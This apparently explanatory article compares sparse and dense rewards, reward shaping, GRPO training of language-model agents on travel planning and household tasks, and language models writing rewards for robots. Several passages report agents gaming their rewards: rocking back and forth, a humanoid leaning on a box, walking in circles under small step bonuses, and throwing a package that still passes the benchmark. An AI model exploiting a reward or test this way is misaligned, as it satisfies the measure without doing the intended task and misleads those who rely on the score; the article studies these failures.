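The agents in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, which turn crystals for X-ray measurements, did catch up under a sparse reward. Their task was much easier to solve by chance. An attempt succeeded if the crystal was within 5 degrees of a target orientation. The test used cubic crystals, whose symmetry gives six equivalent targets that together cover about 1 per cent of all directions. An agent that turns the crystal at random for dozens of steps therefore has a reasonable chance of hitting one.

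The dense reward at step t was

100 × (old distance − new distance) / (starting distance × √t)

with another 100 for reaching the target. Dividing by √t favours quick solutions, but it also means that the penalty for turning away is smaller than the reward for the turn towards the target just before it. The agent can therefore earn something by rocking back and forth. In an episode that starts 40 degrees from the target, rocking by 10 degrees earns about 15 in total, while going straight there earns about 170. This is too little to create the kind of loop that trapped the bicycle.

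The researchers did not report the same comparison for hexagonal or tetragonal crystals, which have fewer equivalent targets. For those, they found that a curriculum reduced the number of turns the agent needed, even with the dense reward. The curriculum resembled the one in Generals.io. The crystal started within 15 degrees of the target, and the range widened by 15 degrees whenever the success rate passed 90 per cent.

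### What the extra practice pays for

In self-play, every game that ends in a capture has a winner and a loser. Once the Generals.io curriculum had produced such games, rewards were no longer rare, but the agent still had to learn which of about 730 turns had decided the result.

If an early choice raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, an agent learning only from results would need about 20,000 games with each option before the difference reached twice its standard error. A good value function reduces the number of games needed because it assigns a higher value to the better position within a few turns. But the agent first has to learn that function from the same noisy results. A shaping potential provides a rough version of it from the first game. Practice can replace the potential because the agent can eventually learn the function itself, but this takes many games.

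More practice helps only if the agent wins often enough to learn from it. In Lux, agents rewarded only for the game's result stayed at a win rate of about zero against a strong program.

OpenAI concluded from the Dota project that the fundamental improvement it had needed was scale. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota in ten months. If a sparse reward slowed learning tenfold in the full game, as it did in the one-on-one version, equal progress would take more than eight years at that pace.

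Simulators for some games have since become much faster. The new Generals.io simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU, so it could generate the champion's 40 billion turns in about 16 minutes. Most of the seven days must have been spent running and updating the network.

More computing power does not speed up measurements on a laboratory instrument. One X-ray image of the cubic test crystal took 60 seconds, and the agents for cubic crystals trained for 200,000 steps. At one image per step, training on the real instrument would take 139 days of continuous measurement, and a reward that doubled the number of steps would add another 139. The researchers trained the agents in simulation instead.

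## What changes when language models learn from the bonuses or write them?

A language model has already learned from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it rarely starts by guessing at random. An agent that picks the correct turn 90 per cent of the time gets through the corridor of ten junctions in 35 per cent of attempts, compared with one in 1,024 for random guessing, so it can learn from a reward given only at the end.

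The head start disappears as tasks get longer. With 100 junctions, the same agent succeeds once in about 38,000 attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports the same exponential pattern and describes a simulated task that took more than 12 million samples to produce one success.

Language models can also write the bonuses for other agents, which lets researchers compare their rewards with those written by people.

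### Learning from a group of attempts

Many researchers train language models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that does without a value function. The model makes several attempts at the same request, often eight, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. Partial credit helps here because it can give a near miss a higher reward than a much worse attempt.

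### Four rewards for a travel plan

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the TravelPlanner benchmark. The model uses search tools to look up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. Automatic checks cover eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the user's requirements, such as a budget. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

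The study compared four rewards:

- **Sum** is the dense reward. It adds the share of commonsense rules met, the share of user requirements met, 1 for each of these two categories that is complete, and 1 for full success.
- **Macro** is semi-sparse and keeps only the last three of those five terms.
- **Success** gives 1 for a fully correct plan and 0 otherwise.
- **Curriculum** uses the sum for the first two passes through the training requests, macro for the next two and success for the last.

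For a request with four user requirements, the first three rewards work out as follows:

| Plan | Sum | Macro | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 rules, 2 of 4 requirements | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 rules, 2 of 4 requirements | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All of these rewards arrive when the plan is finished. "Dense" here means finer partial credit, not more frequent rewards, so the model can't tell from them which step went wrong.

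*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same set of rewards and stated that they all preserve the same optimal policy. That is true for a model that can always write a perfect plan, but a weaker model may face a trade-off. If it always meets every rule and half the requirements, it earns 2.5 under the sum without ever succeeding. If it succeeds 40 per cent of the time and earns nothing otherwise, it earns only 2 on average.

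### Which reward won

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger model. This raised success rates from about zero to between 6.9 and 19.7 per cent. If all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success 44 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 83 per cent for the largest. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true shares are lower, but the models could clearly earn the success reward.

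The table gives success rates on 1,000 new travel requests and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the models answered with a Wikipedia search tool.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | Sum | Macro | Success | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, travel | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | **34.9%** |
| 3 billion, travel | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | **49.9%** |
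| 7 billion, travel | 19.7% | **62.8%** | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| 1.5 billion, questions | 11.5% | 24.3% | **25.6%** | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion, questions | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | **35.0%** |
| 7 billion, questions | 41.9% | 36.7% | **42.9%** | 38.7% | 41.1% |

On travel planning, the curriculum performed best for the two smaller models and the sum performed best for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged guidance and that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient. The figures don't fully support the second conclusion. The success reward was never the best, but it came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best result. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs, for which the study gives no error bars.

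Model size and the training algorithm affected success more than the choice of reward did. Increasing the model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters nearly doubled the success rate under the summed reward. For the smallest model, replacing GRPO with an algorithm that explores more raised success from 30.1 to 37.5 per cent under the macro reward, a bigger gain than any change of reward produced.

The sum did lower the largest model's accuracy on the factual questions, by 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overly dense rewards, which they think tie the model too closely to the travel format. But the success reward, the sparsest of the four, also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points, so density cannot be the whole explanation.

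### An 8-billion-parameter model that could not start

Zhu and colleagues got a very different result with the success reward. They trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, with five runs per reward. All five of the smaller model's runs collapsed under the success reward, and three of five collapsed under the macro reward. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.9 per cent with the sum. The 32-billion-parameter model reached at least 42 per cent with every reward.

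Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model learned nothing useful from a reward that was enough for Wu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, most likely because it started with a lower success rate. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on successful plans, which did part of the job of shaping. Zhu and colleagues did not. Their smaller model began with a success rate of zero and did not even produce plans in the required format. Their larger one began at 0.6 per cent, which would give a success in about 5 per cent of groups. The two studies also used different model families and amounts of training data, but the pattern suggests that the starting success rate matters more than size itself.

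Wu and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on hard requests, it reached 25.9 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent when they trained it on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

Zhu and colleagues found no significant benefit from the curriculum, but five runs could easily be too few to detect the advantage of 1 to 3 points that Wu and colleagues report for smaller models. On tasks outside travel planning, Zhu and colleagues' models mostly kept or improved their scores, but the tests were different, so this does not rule out the loss on factual questions.

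After longer training on the sum, Zhu and colleagues' two models finished nearly equal, at 56.4 and 56.9 per cent. The smaller model came close to that level with about 3.5 times less computation.

### Milestones along the way

Partial credit at the end still gives every action in an attempt the same score. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of this uniform scoring in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. A model trained with GRPO and a success-only reward completed 76.7 per cent of short tasks but 53.5 per cent of long ones. During training, 39 to 47 per cent of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, so they received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. Credit was also inconsistent. At the worst point, more than 40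 per cent of actions repeated in identical situations gained credit in one attempt and lost it in another.

Their method, BEACON, detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as picking up the right object. An action taken k steps before a milestone earns

milestone reward × 0.95ᵏ

The action that completes the milestone gets the full amount, and an action ten steps earlier gets 60 per cent of it. Actions after the last milestone get nothing. BEACON then compares these rewards only among attempts that reached the same milestone, so a good search for an object keeps its credit even if the model later puts the object in the wrong place. BEACON adds the result of this comparison to GRPO's usual comparison of final outcomes.

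The table includes a third method, GiGPO, which uses no milestones. It compares actions that different attempts took in the same state.

| Test and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long household tasks, 1.5 billion | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| Long household tasks, 7 billion | 64.7% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
| Online shopping, 7 billion | 66.1% | 72.8% | 79.7% |
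| Science experiments, 1.5 billion | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Science experiments, 7 billion | 49.1% | 53.4% | 64.3% |

On the long household tasks, GiGPO alone achieved about two-thirds of BEACON's gain for the smaller model. Much of the improvement therefore came from crediting individual actions, which did not require human knowledge of the task. In the science experiments, where the environment signals subgoals, GiGPO achieved only about a fifth of the gain.

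BEACON keeps the weight on its milestone bonuses fixed throughout training, and the models still completed at least 90 per cent of long household tasks. These milestones are hard to skip, like the steps for making soup in Overcooked, so rewarding them is unlikely to teach a bad habit.

The larger model gained less from milestones than the smaller one, but it still gained at least 13 points on each test in the table. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the gain did not decline with size. It trained models to build machine-learning systems and tested them on 22 past competitions. With a reward for reaching successive levels of performance, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in six competitions (27.3 per cent). With a reward only for correct format and a gold-level result, it won medals in three (13.6 per cent). The sample is small, but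 the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also did better with milestones. Gold-level results were too rare at the start to teach the models much.

### A language model as reward designer

Designers usually write rewards for robots as short programs that read positions and speeds from a simulator. Language models can write such programs too. Eureka, a 2023 system, had a model propose several rewards, trained an agent on each, and gave the model the numerical results so it could write better ones.

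*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added video feedback. Its system, RDA, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write several candidate rewards. After an agent trains on each candidate, GPT-5 examines images of the agent's behaviour, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. It then revises the best reward, and the cycle runs five times.

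In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a box and push it to a target. With an early reward, the robot learned to lean on the box with its torso. GPT-5 identified weak hand contact as the problem and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact score of whichever hand had the weaker contact. The robot then earned almost no reward for moving the box unless both hands were on it.

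Lee and colleagues compared RDA with the dense rewards written by the benchmarks' developers. They measured success with each benchmark's own test, and alignment by having another language model rate from videos how well the behaviour matched the instruction.

| Reward | ManiSkill, 12 tabletop tasks: success, alignment | HumanoidBench, 4 whole-body tasks: success, alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' dense reward | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.08, 0.25 |
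| Eureka | 0.87, 0.87 | slightly above RDA, 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.42, 0.70 |

With a sparse reward, the success rate on ManiSkill was only 0.17, so these tasks needed shaping. Replacing the human reward raised performance on both benchmarks, and RDA was the only method to solve plugging in a charger, the hardest tabletop task.

This does not show that a language model writes better rewards than a person with the same opportunities to test and revise them. RDA trained 20 agents per tabletop task and 40 per humanoid task, revising its rewards as it went, while the developers' rewards stayed fixed. The students who wrote rewards for the drawer-opening robot, by contrast, could watch videos and revise. RDA's success also depended heavily on the number of candidates per round. On two representative tasks, its average success was 0.20 with one candidate and 1.0 with eight.

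RDA did not remove the problem of a limiting heuristic either. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the robot from throwing it, much as a standing bonus discouraged the sumo wrestlers from attacking. Eureka's rewards had a different fault. The robot trained on them got the package to the target by throwing it. Annealing the bonus would not necessarily fix this, because a thrown package counts as a success on the benchmark.

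### How model-written rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines the mistakes more closely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote rewards for PPO agents in grid worlds where the agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two kinds of error recurred.

The first was "reward flooding", in which small bonuses on every step outweigh the task reward. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, much like the bicycle, and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. The second was misunderstanding the environment, for example by using the wrong number for an action. Bonuses too weak to guide the agent were rarer.

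To fix such errors, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes, sent Haiku the results with a warning about the likely fault, and asked for a revision, up to three times. The table gives success rates after full training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
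| Corridor with a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door and box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Gap in the lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision always improved on the first attempt in these tasks, but in the last two the agent did better with no shaping. The human reward was the best on the first task and far behind on the second, so neither humans nor language models were reliably better designers.

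Further tests made diagnosis look less important. When Haiku received only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6 per cent on the first task and 11.5 per cent on the second. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of the current reward, brought success back up to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice that a designer could give before the first attempt.

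The researchers then provided that advice and a complete description of the environment for the first attempt, and repeated the comparison with three language models. Revision raised the average in five of six cases, but no gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku, revision lowered success on the corridor task from 52.1 to 46.5 per cent. A simpler method tried two rewards, chose the better one and revised it twice using numerical results. It had higher averages than diagnosis on both tasks, but again the differences were not significant.

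Diagnosis can also lead a language model to damage a good reward. The study's simulated runners had no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program always recorded a high reward but a success rate of zero. It warned of cheating every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Potentials learned from pictures

A safer way to use an unreliable designer is to let it supply only a potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a small model that reads images and text sees two pictures of a robot's workspace and picks the one closer to the goal. A network learns a score r(s) that fits these choices, and the potential is

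Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s))

The sigmoid function maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, so the potential stays below the goal reward of 1. The potential is zero in terminal states, but Bahrpeyma's doubt about the method's guarantee remains.

The pictures were hard to judge, and on four tabletop tasks the model chose correctly only 48 to 59 per cent of the time. Always picking the same side would have scored 49.5 per cent. On a button-pressing task where the model's accuracy was 59 per cent, agents still learned faster than with the benchmark's human-written dense reward. On two tasks where its accuracy was no better than chance, agents did slightly better than with the sparse reward but worse than with the human-written one.

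The researchers also tried adding a reward learned from the same kind of choices directly to the task reward. This interfered with learning a good policy on three of five tasks. The model's judgement did much less harm when used as a potential. When the researchers replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer, agents learned slowly at first but still improved at the task later.
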